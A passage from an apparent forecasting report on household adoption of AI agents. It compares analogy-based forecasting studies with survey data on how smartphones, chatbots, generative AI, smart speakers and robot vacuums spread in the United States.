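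| Basis of the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Bass curve fitted afterwards to the product's own sales | 14% |
| Best single comparison, chosen with hindsight | 30% |
| One comparison chosen at random | 69% |
| The most similar product | 65% |
| The three most similar products | 59% |
| The five most similar products | 53% |
| All 23 products | 53% |

With an error of 53 percent, the forecast for a product that sold a million units in an average year was typically off by about 530,000 units a year. Real forecasts would probably do worse, because the researchers took each new product's ceiling from its later sales, which nobody could have known at launch. They also left out older products that had fewer than five years of sales figures or whose sales no sensible Bass curve fitted, which probably excluded many failures.

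Matching products by their features hardly helped. The researchers compared products on 13 features, including portability, price relative to wages and usefulness to a small business. Choosing the single most similar product was not significantly better than choosing one at random. Using several products helped, though adding more than five or six made little further difference.

Errors for individual products varied widely around the averages. Forecasts based on the three most similar products had an error of only 29 percent for smartphones but 269 percent for personal video recorders. For set-top internet devices, such as WebTV, the error was 78 percent even though the forecast started with the right ceiling.

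Matching can still be useful despite these results, because the test covered only electronic goods that people bought. It could not show whether a free app spreads differently from a machine, and those two seem to differ much more than a portable CD player and a fax machine do. But the results are a good reason to use all six technologies in the earlier table and to distrust any forecast that depends on one supposedly perfect match.

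Green and Armstrong tested a more formal way of using comparisons. They asked experts to list as many similar cases as they could, rate how similar each one was, and match its outcome to one of several possible outcomes for the new case. The researchers then derived the forecast by a fixed rule, normally taking the outcome of the case rated most similar. Across eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, these forecasts were right 46 percent of the time. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32 percent of the time, and guessing would have been right 28 percent.

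Forecasts from experts who could think of at least two similar cases were right 56 percent of the time, against 38 percent for those who thought of only one. In 22 instances, experts made a prediction that contradicted their own comparisons. A quarter of those predictions were right, whereas a fixed rule for combining the comparisons would have been right 45 percent of the time. These results come from a small sample of eight conflicts, and the experts picked outcomes from a list, which is easier than predicting a whole adoption curve. Still, a forecaster of household agents can copy the procedure by writing down the comparisons and the rule for combining them before calculating a result.

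Comparisons with earlier technologies are more useful for estimating the shape of an adoption curve than its ceiling. In their review, Goodwin and colleagues recommend estimating the ceiling separately and warn that forecasting by analogy may be inadvisable for radical innovations. Household agents may well be a radical innovation, but unaided judgement has no better record than analogy.

Early data from the product itself can make some forecasts more precise. *Forecasting new product trial with analogous series* (Wright and Stern, 2015) found that the number of people who try a new brand in its first thirteen weeks accurately predicts how many will try it in its first year. Muse completes its thirteenth week on December 8, 2026. If the finding holds for apps, forecasters will then have a fair idea of how many people will have tried Muse by September 2027, but not of how many will still be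 using it.

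## Smartphones and chatbots: two fast adoptions

Of the six technologies compared here, only smartphones and chatbots serve one person, as software agents do. Both spread quickly in the United States. Smartphones reached half of American adults about five and a half years after the first iPhone came out, and chatbots reached half a little over three years after ChatGPT came out. The size of this gap depends on the starting date and on what counts as use.

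### The smartphone record

Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) compiles more than twenty years of surveys of US adults about their phones. Questions about smartphones began in May 2011. The table shows the last result from each year in which Pew asked them.

| Survey ended | Own a smartphone | Own any cellphone |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 35% | 83% |
| December 2012 | 45% | 87% |
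| October 2013 | 58% | 92% |
| December 2014 | 59% | 89% |
| November 2015 | 69% | 91% |
| November 2016 | 77% | 95% |
| January 2018 | 77% | 95% |
| February 2019 | 81% | 96% |
| February 2021 | 85% | 97% |
| September 2023 | 90% | 97% |
| June 2024 | 91% | 98% |
| June 2025 | 91% | 98% |
| June 2026 | 91% | 98% |

Smartphone ownership in Pew's surveys has twice levelled off and then risen again. It rose only one point in the fourteen months to the end of 2014, reaching 59 percent, and a forecaster could easily have concluded then that it had hit its ceiling. Four months later Pew found 67 percent. Ownership also stayed at 77 percent from late 2016 to early 2018 before rising again. Some of this unevenness is sampling error, since two surveys about five weeks apart in early 2012 gave 39 and 45 percent. Pew also switched from telephone interviews to web and mail in 2023, so part of the rise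 from 85 to 90 percent may come from the new method. The current 91 percent looks more like a real ceiling, because it has held for three years and few adults still have a basic phone to replace.

Pew's series leaves out the slow early years. In 1994, IBM sold the Simon, a touchscreen phone that could send email and faxes. Nokia's Communicator followed in 1996, and by the mid-2000s many professionals carried a BlackBerry. Smartphones reached half of US adults in January 2013, more than 18 years after the Simon and five and a half years after the iPhone went on sale in June 2007.

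The choice of starting point matters for agents because nobody yet knows whether Muse is more like the Simon or the iPhone. Counting from Muse's launch, half of adults would use an agent by early 2032 if adoption took as long as it did for smartphones after the iPhone's launch, but not until 2045 if it took as long as it did after the Simon's. Most comparisons start with the iPhone, which became the obvious starting point only after it succeeded.

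### Why smartphones spread

Most people who bought a smartphone already had a cellphone. Between May 2011 and November 2016, smartphone ownership rose by 42 percentage points while cellphone ownership rose by only 12, so on balance about 30 of the 42 points came from people who replaced a basic phone.

Carriers commonly offered customers a new phone every two years, but many people with basic phones did not take the opportunity to switch to a smartphone. About 35 percent of adults still had a basic phone in May 2013. Hardly any would have if everyone with a basic phone in May 2011 had chosen a smartphone at the next opportunity.

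Carriers also lowered the upfront price of smartphones. The first iPhone cost $499 or $599. A year later AT&T sold the next model for $199 to customers who signed a two-year contract, and recovered the difference through their monthly bills.

Meanwhile the phones became more useful. The second iPhone ran on a faster mobile network than the first, and carriers began building still faster networks at the end of 2010. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, so someone who had bought a phone for calls and email could later use it to deposit a cheque or order a taxi. In some homes the phone also replaced a broadband subscription. Pew finds that 16 percent of adults now have a smartphone but no home broadband, twice the share in 2013. Among those with household incomes below $30,000, the share is 29 percent.

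These causes all operated in the same years, so the ownership figures can't show how much each one contributed. Some of them also apply to software agents. Likely users of these agents already have phones and often chatbot accounts, and companies can add new abilities after people sign up. Contracts matter less for a free app but may matter a great deal for a home robot.

### Who came late

Older people adopted smartphones years after everyone else. In 2021, 61 percent of Americans aged 65 and over had one, compared with 96 percent of those under 30, according to Pew figures reported by PhoneArena. By 2026 the older group had reached 79 percent. The adult population as a whole passed 61 percent around the start of 2015 and 79 percent in 2018, so older people were about six years behind in 2021 and about eight years behind in 2026. Adults with household incomes below $30,000 are similarly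 late, at 80 percent.

A forecast for all US homes has to include these groups, although they account for few of any new app's early users. A fifth of people over 65 still have no smartphone to install Muse on. They could reach an agent through a computer or a kitchen speaker, but a forecaster who assumes every household will behave like 30-year-olds will overestimate how many homes will eventually use an agent, or how soon they will reach that level.

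### The chatbot record

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 percent of US adults said in February that they use chatbots, up from 33 percent in the summer of 2024. About a quarter of adults use one daily. Pew's figure for ChatGPT, which it has tracked for longer, rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 23, 34 and then 44 percent in 2026.

Pew changed its question between these surveys. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and the question was whether they had ever used one. The 2026 figure is for people who say they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up could truthfully answer yes to the older question and no to the newer one, so the change in tense probably understates growth. On the other hand, the 2026 survey listed ChatGPT alongside other chatbots, which may have reminded some people of ones they use. Pew's 16-point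 rise is good evidence of fast growth, but it can't reliably give an exact rate.

Older adults have been slower to adopt chatbots, as they were with smartphones. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly three-quarters of adults aged 65 and over never use chatbots. The quarter who do put this age group's adoption about two years behind that of adults overall. This is a much shorter lag than with smartphones, though lags tend to lengthen as an adoption curve flattens.

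In the same survey, only 21 percent of non-users thought it at least somewhat likely that they would use a chatbot in the next twelve months, and most of the rest were uninterested. If those 21 percent start and nobody stops, about 60 percent of adults will use chatbots in February 2027. People predict their own behaviour badly, and many who said in 2011 that they didn't need a smartphone presumably own one now. Still, the answers are a reason not to assume that the next 16 points will come as quickly as the last 16.

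Chatbots have no clear lead over smartphones in speed of adoption if we compare daily chatbot use with smartphone ownership. Daily chatbot use stood at 24 percent a little over three years after ChatGPT's launch, and smartphone ownership was at 35 percent nearly four years after the iPhone's. Daily use is the closer match to ownership because almost everyone who owns a smartphone uses it every day. Chatbots look much faster if we instead compare smartphone ownership with the 49 percent who ever use a chatbot.

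The polling firm Verasight found that 64 percent of adults had used AI tools in the month before its survey of December 2025 and January 2026, and describes this adoption as about twice as fast as that of television in the 1950s. But buying a television then was a large purchase, while someone could count as an AI user after taking a few seconds to ask a chatbot one question that month.

### Against the personal computer and the internet

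*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) provides the most careful historical comparison. It uses a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images, audio or video on request. The survey follows the wording of questions the US government had used for computers since 1984 ("Do you use a computer for your job?"), which removes a common reason adoption curves don't match, differences in how the questions are asked.

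Years here are counted from each technology's first mass-market product. The personal computer, counted from the 1981 IBM PC, reached 20 percent of people in its third year and 70 percent in its twenty-second. The internet, counted from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995, went from 20 percent in year two to 60 percent in year seven, then took about two more decades to reach 90 percent. Generative AI was at about 40 percent after two years.

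Almost all of generative AI's lead over the computer came from use outside work. At work the two were close, with 27 percent of workers using generative AI after two years and 25 percent using computers after three. Outside work the figures were 34 percent and 5 percent. The paper suggests cost as a likely reason, because home computers were expensive and ChatGPT was free. If so, adoption speed is a poor measure of how much people value a product.

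The starting dates are debatable, as the paper acknowledges. Bick and colleagues chose them partly by asking ChatGPT. Three popular home computers were already on sale in 1977, and counting from then would add four years to the computer's adoption time. Generative AI adoption would also look slower if the count began in 2020, when OpenAI first let developers build products on GPT-3.

The survey's quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* rose every quarter from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Generative AI has therefore passed in about three and a half years the level that the internet took seven years to reach. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* is the better series for homes. It rose from 45.9 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 54.8 percent a year later.

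These figures are best taken from the same version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. The 2024 working paper put adoption in late 2024 at about 40 percent, but the version published in *Management Science* in 2026 gives 45 percent. A forecaster who compared the working paper's figure with the latest one from the quarterly series would find growth of 22 percentage points, while the series alone shows about 16.

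The surveys also rely on volunteers. *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) draws on an online panel of about 15 million people who have signed up for surveys, and participants receive between $1.65 and $2.75 each. People who answer online surveys for money may well be quicker than average to try a chatbot, so the economists compared their results with a Pew survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. Pew found that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, and the economists' surveys found 29 percent later that year. Since ChatGPT was growing in the meantime, the panel does not seem to exaggerate its use by much.

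### Counting ChatGPT's users

OpenAI publishes its own worldwide user counts. ChatGPT had over 300 million weekly users in December 2024. Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, said it had 500 million at the end of March 2025 and was on track for 700 million that August (quoted in Willison, 2025). It reached 900 million in late February 2026 (CTV News) and 1.2 billion by the start of November, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). The latest report, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, from December 3, also gives more than 1.2 billion.

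ChatGPT's growth was uneven. It added 200 million weekly users in about four months of 2025, then took almost seven months to add the next 200 million. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 but got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The company misjudged the date of a near-term milestone even though it had better data on ChatGPT than any outsider.

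These totals are useful as a measure of how many people OpenAI can reach when it adds an agent to the ChatGPT app. They don't belong on a US adoption curve, because they include users in other countries and people who use ChatGPT only at work.

### Why surveys disagree

Estimates of the share of Americans using AI in the winter of 2025–26 range from 38 to 64 percent. Besides the surveys already described, Parks Associates' *Only 16% of households use a paid version of an AI application* counts homes with an internet connection, while S&P Global (2025) and Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* count online adults. PYMNTS's *AI Becomes a Daily Habit* (2026) covers all adults but includes a broader range of consumer AI tools.

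| Survey | Date | Group | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | Adults | Used AI tools in the past month | 64% |
| Parks Associates | Late 2025 | Internet households | Use generative AI tools | 58% |
| Bick and colleagues | Early 2026 | Adults aged 18–64 | Use generative AI | 58% |
| PYMNTS | January 2026 | Adults | Use consumer AI tools | 54% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Adults | Ever use chatbots | 49% |
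| S&P Global | Late 2025 | Internet adults | Use a generative AI tool | 46% |
| Forrester | Late 2025 | Online adults | Have used generative AI | 38% |

Age accounts for most of the difference between Bick and colleagues' estimate and Pew's. People over 65 make up a little under a quarter of US adults, and about a quarter of them use chatbots. If 58 percent of younger adults use generative AI, then about 50 percent of all adults do, which is almost exactly Pew's figure.

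Parks Associates and Forrester are 20 points apart. Counting homes instead of people could in principle explain the gap, but the figures for ChatGPT don't fit that explanation. By the earlier formula for two-adult homes, if 35 percent of adults used AI and each adopted independently, 58 percent of homes would have a user. The share of homes with a user should normally be higher than the share of adults who use it, yet Parks Associates finds ChatGPT in 38 percent of internet households, while Pew finds that 44 percent of adults use it. Parks Associates surveyed heads of household, and perhaps many of them answered only for themselves or didn't know what their teenagers were using.

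Forrester's low figure is harder to explain. It counts anyone who has ever used generative AI, while Verasight's counts only use in the past month, so Forrester's should be higher. Forrester notes that most consumers may not know when they are using AI. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than said they use chatbots. Someone who reads those summaries every day might answer yes to a question about "AI tools" and no to one about "generative AI".

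Surveys differ even in how they define daily use. In Pew's survey, about half of chatbot users say they use one about once a day or more. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks several surveys, reports that only a quarter of generative AI users use it every day, though nearly 90 percent use it every week. The survey by Bick and colleagues counts people as daily users only if they used AI on every day of the previous week.

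The surveys differ much less on the growth of adoption than on its level. Parks Associates found a rise of 11 percentage points over the year to late 2025, Bick and colleagues found about 10, and S&P Global found 13 over a slightly longer period. A forecaster can estimate the pace of growth from any of these surveys, provided every point on the curve comes from the same one. Forecasters will also need to use a single survey for each curve when they track agents. Surveys of agent use will probably disagree even more, because many people won't know whether an agent or a chatbot booked their restaurant table.

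### Will agents follow the chatbot curve?

Agents can spread among people who already use chatbots, much as smartphones spread among owners of basic phones. Half of US adults use a chatbot, and OpenAI put Dots inside ChatGPT, so users with access need no new app, account or habit of talking to software. Forrester expects generative AI to grow faster than smartphones did for similar reasons, because it is mostly free and companies build it into software people already have. OpenAI has so far limited Dots to paying customers, a small minority of ChatGPT's users, but it could lift that restriction in a day.

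People also use chatbots for the kind of work that agents do. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2025) examines web browsing on the home devices of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. It concludes, from the other sites people visited while using ChatGPT, that households tend to use the chatbot more for productive tasks, such as education and job searches, than for leisure. A parent who already asks ChatGPT to compare swimming classes needs only a small change of habit to have it fill in the registration form.

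But that small change involves handing over a password and perhaps a bank card, whereas a person can try a chatbot by asking one question and can ignore a bad answer. Before Muse and Dots came out, Forrester found that only a minority of consumers delegated tasks to agents. It expects that the move from giving instructions to delegating will take time and depend on people's anxieties about trust and control.

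Chatbot users have also been selective about what they use chatbots for. In Pew's survey, 42 percent of adults use them to search for information, and 38 percent of employed adults use them for work. The other seven purposes Pew asked about range from entertainment (25 percent) to companionship (4 percent), with medical advice ranking in the middle at 20 percent. Anyone with a chatbot account could use it for any of these purposes, but more than three years after ChatGPT's launch, most users had not taken up most of them.

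If running errands became as popular as the median of those seven purposes, about a fifth of adults would use an agent for it at least occasionally after three years, compared with the half who now use chatbots. The share could be lower because, unlike the seven purposes, errands can require access to an account. It could be higher because an agent that reliably books classes and reorders groceries would save more effort than most current uses of chatbots.

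Smartphone adoption suggests that different stages of adoption may follow separate curves. People bought smartphones first and trusted them with banking later, once the apps existed and friends had used them without losing money. Weekly use of agents could grow almost as fast as chatbot use did, while the number of people who connect a payment card lags years behind. OpenAI could test this by comparing how many ChatGPT users with access to Dots have connected an account and how many have only asked it questions.

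## Smart speakers: a fast start and an early plateau

Amazon began selling the Echo in November 2014 and hoped buyers would shop by talking to it. Most presumably already had an Amazon account with a card and delivery address on file, but few shopped this way. Ownership still grew quickly for several years, then levelled off from 2021 at about a third of Americans.

### The ownership curve

The longest record of smart speaker adoption comes from Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial* (2026), a yearly survey of Americans aged 12 and over. It also covers smartphones, so a forecaster can compare the two products within one survey.

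| Years after the first figure | Own a smart speaker (from 2017) | Own a smartphone (from 2009) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 14% |
| 2 | 23% | 31% |
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 4 | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 35% | 61% |
| 6 | 36% | 71% |
| 7 | 34% | 76% |
| 8 | 35% | 81% |
| 9 | 39% | 83% |

Smart speakers had fallen behind the smartphone adoption curve by 2019, although a forecaster in 2018, with only the first two rows of the table, could reasonably have expected them to spread faster. Speaker ownership then stayed between 33 and 36 percent from 2021 to 2025, while the two stalls in smartphone ownership in Pew's surveys each lasted little more than a year.

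The rise to 39 percent in 2026 could be the start of new growth, but it could also be partly noise. Edison surveyed 2,050 people, and chance can easily shift the difference between two surveys of that size by three points.

Early adoption looks faster when measured by sales than by ownership. Edison and the broadcaster NPR found during 2018 that 18 percent of US adults owned a smart speaker, and that 74 percent of those owners had had one for less than a year, according to PhoneArena's *New report shows that only 18% of adults in the U.S*. By December the share of adults was 21 percent. PhoneArena's *While the number of smart speakers in U.S. households rose 78%* reports that the number of speakers in homes grew from 66.7 million to 118.5 million that year, but the number of owners grew by only 36 percent, so many of the new speakers went to people who already had one.

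Plans to buy were misleading too. In September 2018 the software company Adobe forecast that almost half of US households would have a smart speaker by the start of 2019. Its survey found that 32 percent already owned one and another 16 percent planned to get one over the holidays (Morris, 2018, *Nearly Half of American Households Will Own a Smart Speaker by 2019*). Edison's figure rose 5 points between the 2018 and 2019 surveys, to 23 percent. Adobe therefore seems to have overestimated existing ownership and then forecast about three times the growth that followed.

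Sales are now shrinking. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts that worldwide shipments of smart speakers and displays will fall by 6 percent in 2026, replacing an earlier forecast of modest growth. The number of homes with a speaker won't necessarily fall, because owners are keeping their speakers for longer before replacing them.

### A third of adults, half of households

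Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 35 percent of US adults have a smart speaker. The research firm Parks Associates puts ownership at half of US internet households, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). The two figures can both be right because Pew counts adults and Parks counts internet households.

Pew asked people whether they had a smart speaker alongside a question about smartwatches, which belong to one person. Someone whose husband bought the Echo in the kitchen could reasonably answer no. If everyone had answered for the whole home, Pew's figure would probably be at least as high as Parks Associates', because a survey of adults would count a speaker in a three-adult home three times. By the earlier formula for two-adult homes, if 35 percent of adults own a speaker, 35 to 70 percent of homes could have one.

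Parks Associates also includes smart displays, which are speakers with a screen, and leaves out homes without internet. If a tenth of all homes have neither internet nor a speaker, half of internet households is 45 percent of all households. The trade publication Radio Ink reported Pew's share of adults as a share of homes in its headline, *AI-Linked Smart Speakers Reach 35% of US Homes, Pew Finds*.

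The household figure is the better guide to how many homes an upgrade could reach, because anyone in a home can use its speaker.

### Why ownership levelled off

Smart speaker ownership grew fast until 2021, then levelled off near a third of the population, while smartphone ownership went on to reach nine in ten people. An explanation of the plateau has to account for both when growth stopped and at what level.

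The usual explanation is that people found little to do with a speaker. According to internal Amazon documents obtained by Bloomberg and described by Tech Monitor, most owners used only three voice functions: playing music, setting a timer and turning on lights. Within three hours of switching the device on, most users had discovered half the features they would ever use. Adobe's 2018 survey had found similar habits, with 70 percent playing music, 64 percent asking for the weather and 53 percent asking casual questions.

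But people used speakers just as narrowly in 2018, when ownership was climbing, so narrow use can't explain why growth stopped when it did. It better explains the level at which ownership plateaued. Most owners in the NPR and Edison survey saw the speaker as a replacement for an AM/FM radio. Once the people who wanted a radio that could set timers had bought a speaker, everybody else had little new reason to buy one.

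Losing early users does not seem to have been the main problem for smart speakers. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?* reports that in some years 15 to 25 percent of new Alexa users were no longer active in their second week. Amazon evidently found this worrying, but at least three-quarters were still active, so a product can keep most of its early users and still plateau early. Sensor Tower put Muse's day-fourteen retention at 23 percent, but that is a stricter measure because it counts only people who returned on that particular day.

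Phones do most of what a speaker does, but 81 percent of Americans aged 12 and over already had a smartphone in 2017, when the speaker boom was beginning. The spread of smart TVs fits the timing of the plateau better. Edison's figure for smart TV ownership rose from 61 percent in 2021 to 81 percent in 2026. Barrett Media reports that the share of weekly podcast listeners who use a smart speaker for podcasts fell from 31 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025, while 32 percent now use a smart TV. Paul Riismandel, president of Signal Hill Insights, which co-published the podcast data, told Barrett Media he was not certain that the spread of smart TVs had anything to do with the speaker plateau. The podcast figures also measure use, not ownership, and someone who moves their listening to the television usually still owns the speaker.

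Riismandel also thinks that some people dislike having a device in the room that listens. That is plausible, but it is hard to find evidence that privacy worries caused the plateau. They did not prevent the rapid growth before 2021, and half of adults use chatbots even though 71 percent of adults told Pew that AI will make their personal information less secure.

Pew's breakdown by income again suggests that adoption depends on usefulness. Among upper-income adults, 46 percent have a smart speaker, compared with 27 percent of lower-income adults. Price probably explains part of the gap, but basic models cost as little as $25 in 2018. Upper-income adults are also about three times as likely to have a smart thermostat, and a speaker is more useful in a home with other devices it can control.

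In 2020, Amazon concluded internally that the smart speaker market had "passed its growth phase" and expected it to grow only 1.2 percent a year. When Bloomberg published this, Amazon replied that the documents were outdated or inaccurate and that Alexa was still growing, according to Tom's Guide's *People quickly grow tired of Alexa, report claims*. By Edison's figures, the internal analysis was about a year early, since ownership rose another six points by the 2021 survey and then barely moved for four years.

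### Shopping by voice

Amazon sold Echo speakers cheaply because it expected to earn the money back when owners used them to buy things. *Alexa, why is your department shrinking?* (Carpenter, 2022) cites a 2020 survey by eMarketer and Bizrate Insights in which 2 percent of respondents regularly used voice shopping tools and 63 percent had no interest in them.

It is unclear how much this miscalculation cost Amazon. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to GeekWire. That total also covers Kindles, Fire TV sticks and video doorbells, as Thurrott's *Amazon Reportedly Lost Over $25 Billion on its Devices Business* points out, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from Echo speakers. A former senior employee told the Journal, "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer." Amazon said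 that it looks at the value created when customers use its services, not just when they buy devices, and that the division had built numerous profitable businesses.

Poor voice sales explain Amazon's losses much better than they explain the plateau in ownership, since people are unlikely to decide against buying a speaker because other owners don't shop with it. The losses could have slowed adoption by leading Amazon to cut back, but the large layoffs in its devices division came in November 2022, after ownership had stopped growing.

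Voice shopping is relevant to forecasts of agents because speaker owners bought little by voice even though they faced few obstacles. Amazon already had its customers' payment details, and in the NPR and Edison survey of December 2018, 53 percent of owners used their speakers daily or nearly every day. Part of the reason is probably that a shopper who only hears a product's name can't look at the product or easily compare it with others.

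Owning a device and delegating tasks to it therefore need separate adoption curves. In 2020, 27 percent of Americans aged 12 and over owned a smart speaker. If the shopping survey was representative and all its regular voice shoppers used a speaker, about one in thirteen owners regularly bought things through it. A looser measure gives a higher figure, as it does for agents. In Adobe's survey, 17 percent said they used voice services to order food.

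The old Alexa is an imperfect precedent for agents. It makes them look too promising because someone who tells a speaker to reorder cat food has already decided what to buy, while an agent may have to choose. But a capable agent can also compare products, explain its choice and send pictures to a phone. Better software may change people's minds if they avoided voice shopping because it was clumsy, but it won't if they prefer to choose things themselves.

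### Upgrading the speakers already in homes

Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home are a large test of whether better software is enough, because they run on speakers that people bought years ago for music and timers.

Amazon began offering Alexa+ to some US customers in early 2025. It reached Japan on October 29, 2026, where it is free at first but will later cost 3,000 yen a month for people without Prime, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026). Google began moving its speakers from Google Assistant to Gemini a little over a year ago. Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, reports that Google will retire Assistant on August 2, 2027. After that, owners who want to keep talking to a Google speaker will have to use Gemini, so a count of homes with the new assistant will include families who never chose it.

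Alexa devices far outnumber the homes that have them. In June 2024 an Amazon spokesperson told Fortune that homes around the world had over half a billion Alexa-enabled devices (Daniel, 2024). Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, put the number of homes at 100 million, with 400 million devices between them, according to BusinessGhana's *As Alexa turns 10 Amazon looks to generative AI*. At four devices per home, a forecaster who counted each upgraded device as a household would overstate adoption fourfold.

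User counts are also hard to interpret. In October Amazon (2026) put the number of people using "the new Alexa experiences" in the hundreds of millions. It reported that they spoke to the assistant two to three times as much as before and made more complicated requests. Amazon did not define these experiences in the announcement or give a number for speakers. The experiences may include Alexa for Shopping, an assistant in Amazon's online store. Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that more than 400 million customers used that assistant in the past twelve months. Anyone who uses it counts towards that total, whether or not they own an Echo.

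More conversation doesn't necessarily mean more delegation either. A family might talk to Alexa three times as much because it now answers follow-up questions or tells longer bedtime stories. The most useful figure here would be the share of households that complete a booking or purchase through a speaker in a given month, but Amazon has not published it.

The launch of Alexa+ in Japan shows the gap between the tasks Amazon promotes and the ones people mostly ask for. At the event, described in *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), an Amazon manager had Alexa+ check for free weekends, put a rain jacket in a shopping cart and book a restaurant table for four. She said the existing Alexa had played 520 million hours of music and carried out 2.6 billion smart home actions in Japan in a year, but she gave no figure for purchases or bookings.

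Users' comments about Gemini for Home are also mostly about the old tasks. In August 2026 they were complaining of missing and broken features, according to TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’*. By late November some had changed their minds. Steele quotes owners on Reddit who were pleased that lights now respond quickly, including one who said the speakers had "gone back from unusable to usable". Google's latest update speeds up common smart home commands and fixes bugs in follow-up requests and in stopping music (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*). A few forum posts are weak evidence of how most owners feel, but they suggest a risk that purely new products avoid. An upgrade that makes the kitchen timer worse can annoy people before they try to book anything with it.

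Amazon is also trying to improve shopping by speaker. One of its new speakers has a camera and can recognise a cereal box that somebody holds up, so that Alexa can help reorder it. That speaker costs $249.99, and even the new Echo Dot, traditionally the cheap model, costs $99.99. At those prices, most homes that use Alexa+ in the next few years will probably use it on devices they already have.

Earlier usage data can be used to roughly estimate how many homes might delegate tasks through a smart speaker if ownership stays flat. About half of US internet households have a speaker, and a software update could reach these homes. If one in thirteen of them delegated tasks, matching the share of owners who regularly shopped by voice in 2020, that would be about 4 percent of internet households. If delegation became as common as switching appliances on and off was in 2018, when roughly a third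 of owners did that, it would be about 17 percent. The true figure could fall outside this range, particularly if Alexa+ proves much better at errands than its predecessor was at shopping.

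## Home robots: a slow adoption

iRobot, an American company founded by roboticists from MIT, began selling the Roomba robot vacuum in September 2002 for about $200. More than 23 years later, in February 2026, 13 percent of US adults had a robot vacuum that uses AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026). Microwave ovens spread much further in a similar time. The first popular countertop model came out in 1967, and US government energy surveys found microwaves in about 8 percent of homes in 1978 and 79 percent in 1990.

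The robot vacuum is the most successful home robot so far. Robots designed mainly for company or conversation have failed or stalled, and humanoid robots that might do general housework are only starting to go on sale.

### Counting robot vacuums

iRobot reports that it has sold more than 50 million robots. Sales totals like this one give an upper limit on ownership, which would be correct only if every robot had gone to a different American home and still worked.

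| Date | iRobot's home robots sold worldwide | Upper limit as a share of US households |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1 million | 1% |
| 2006 | 2 million | 2% |
| November 2016 | 14 million | 11% |
| 2025 | 50 million | 38% |

The early limits are informative. At most about 1 percent of US homes had a Roomba two years after its launch, while 7 percent of Americans aged 12 and over owned a smart speaker a little over two years after the first Echo came out. The 2025 limit is almost useless because iRobot's sales total includes many robots sold abroad, many replacements for worn-out machines, and robot mops.

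Market share can also mislead, because it measures sales rather than the share of homes that own a robot. In 2016 Colin Angle, then iRobot's chief executive, said that robots made up 20 percent of the worldwide vacuum market (Farber, 2016, *Robot Vacuums Are on the Rise*). If he meant 20 percent of revenue, the figure also overstates how many buyers chose a robot, since the cheapest Roomba then cost $300. If a robot cost three times as much as an ordinary vacuum, for example, robots would bring in 20 percent of revenue with only about 8 percent of the machines sold.

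Pew's 13 percent is a better measure for the US, but it counts only people who said they had a robot vacuum and then said it had AI features. Someone with an old Roomba that turns around when it bumps into a chair would correctly answer no to the second question. Someone whose newer model recognises cables and socks might also answer no, without knowing that this takes AI. Total ownership would be about 16 percent of adults if four in five owners said their vacuum used AI, and 26 percent if only half did. A forecaster who compared Pew's figure with an older survey of all robot vacuums could therefore mistake the difference in definitions for a decline in ownership.

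### Why many homes did without one

Price does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Basic robot vacuums still cost about $200 or less in 2025, little more than half the Roomba's launch price after inflation. Models that empty their own dustbins and wash their own mops cost over $1,000, but people who only wanted a robot that vacuums could buy a basic one.

A bigger problem is that the robot leaves some of the work to its owner. Somebody has to pick up the toys and phone chargers before it starts, pull it out if it gets stuck under the sofa, and afterwards empty the bin and cut the hair off the brushes. Many homes also have stairs, thick rugs or raised door sills. In a home with two floors, the family has to carry the robot up and down the stairs or buy a second one.

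Robot vacuums also competed with ordinary vacuums, which were cheap, familiar and already in nearly every home. An ordinary vacuum could clean the stairs, the sofa and the car as well. Most people who bought a robot presumably kept their old vacuum, so they saved some time but no storage space. The microwave had rivals too, but it heated leftovers in two minutes without anyone preparing the kitchen first.

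Later robots dealt with some of these complaints. In the second half of the 2010s, iRobot added mapping, so a Roomba could clean room by room instead of wandering, and then a dock that emptied the bin. The company sold about 14 million Roombas in the product's first 14 years and about 36 million more robots in the next nine. Better machines probably explain part of this increase, but replacements and new sales abroad must explain some of it too.

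### iRobot's bankruptcy

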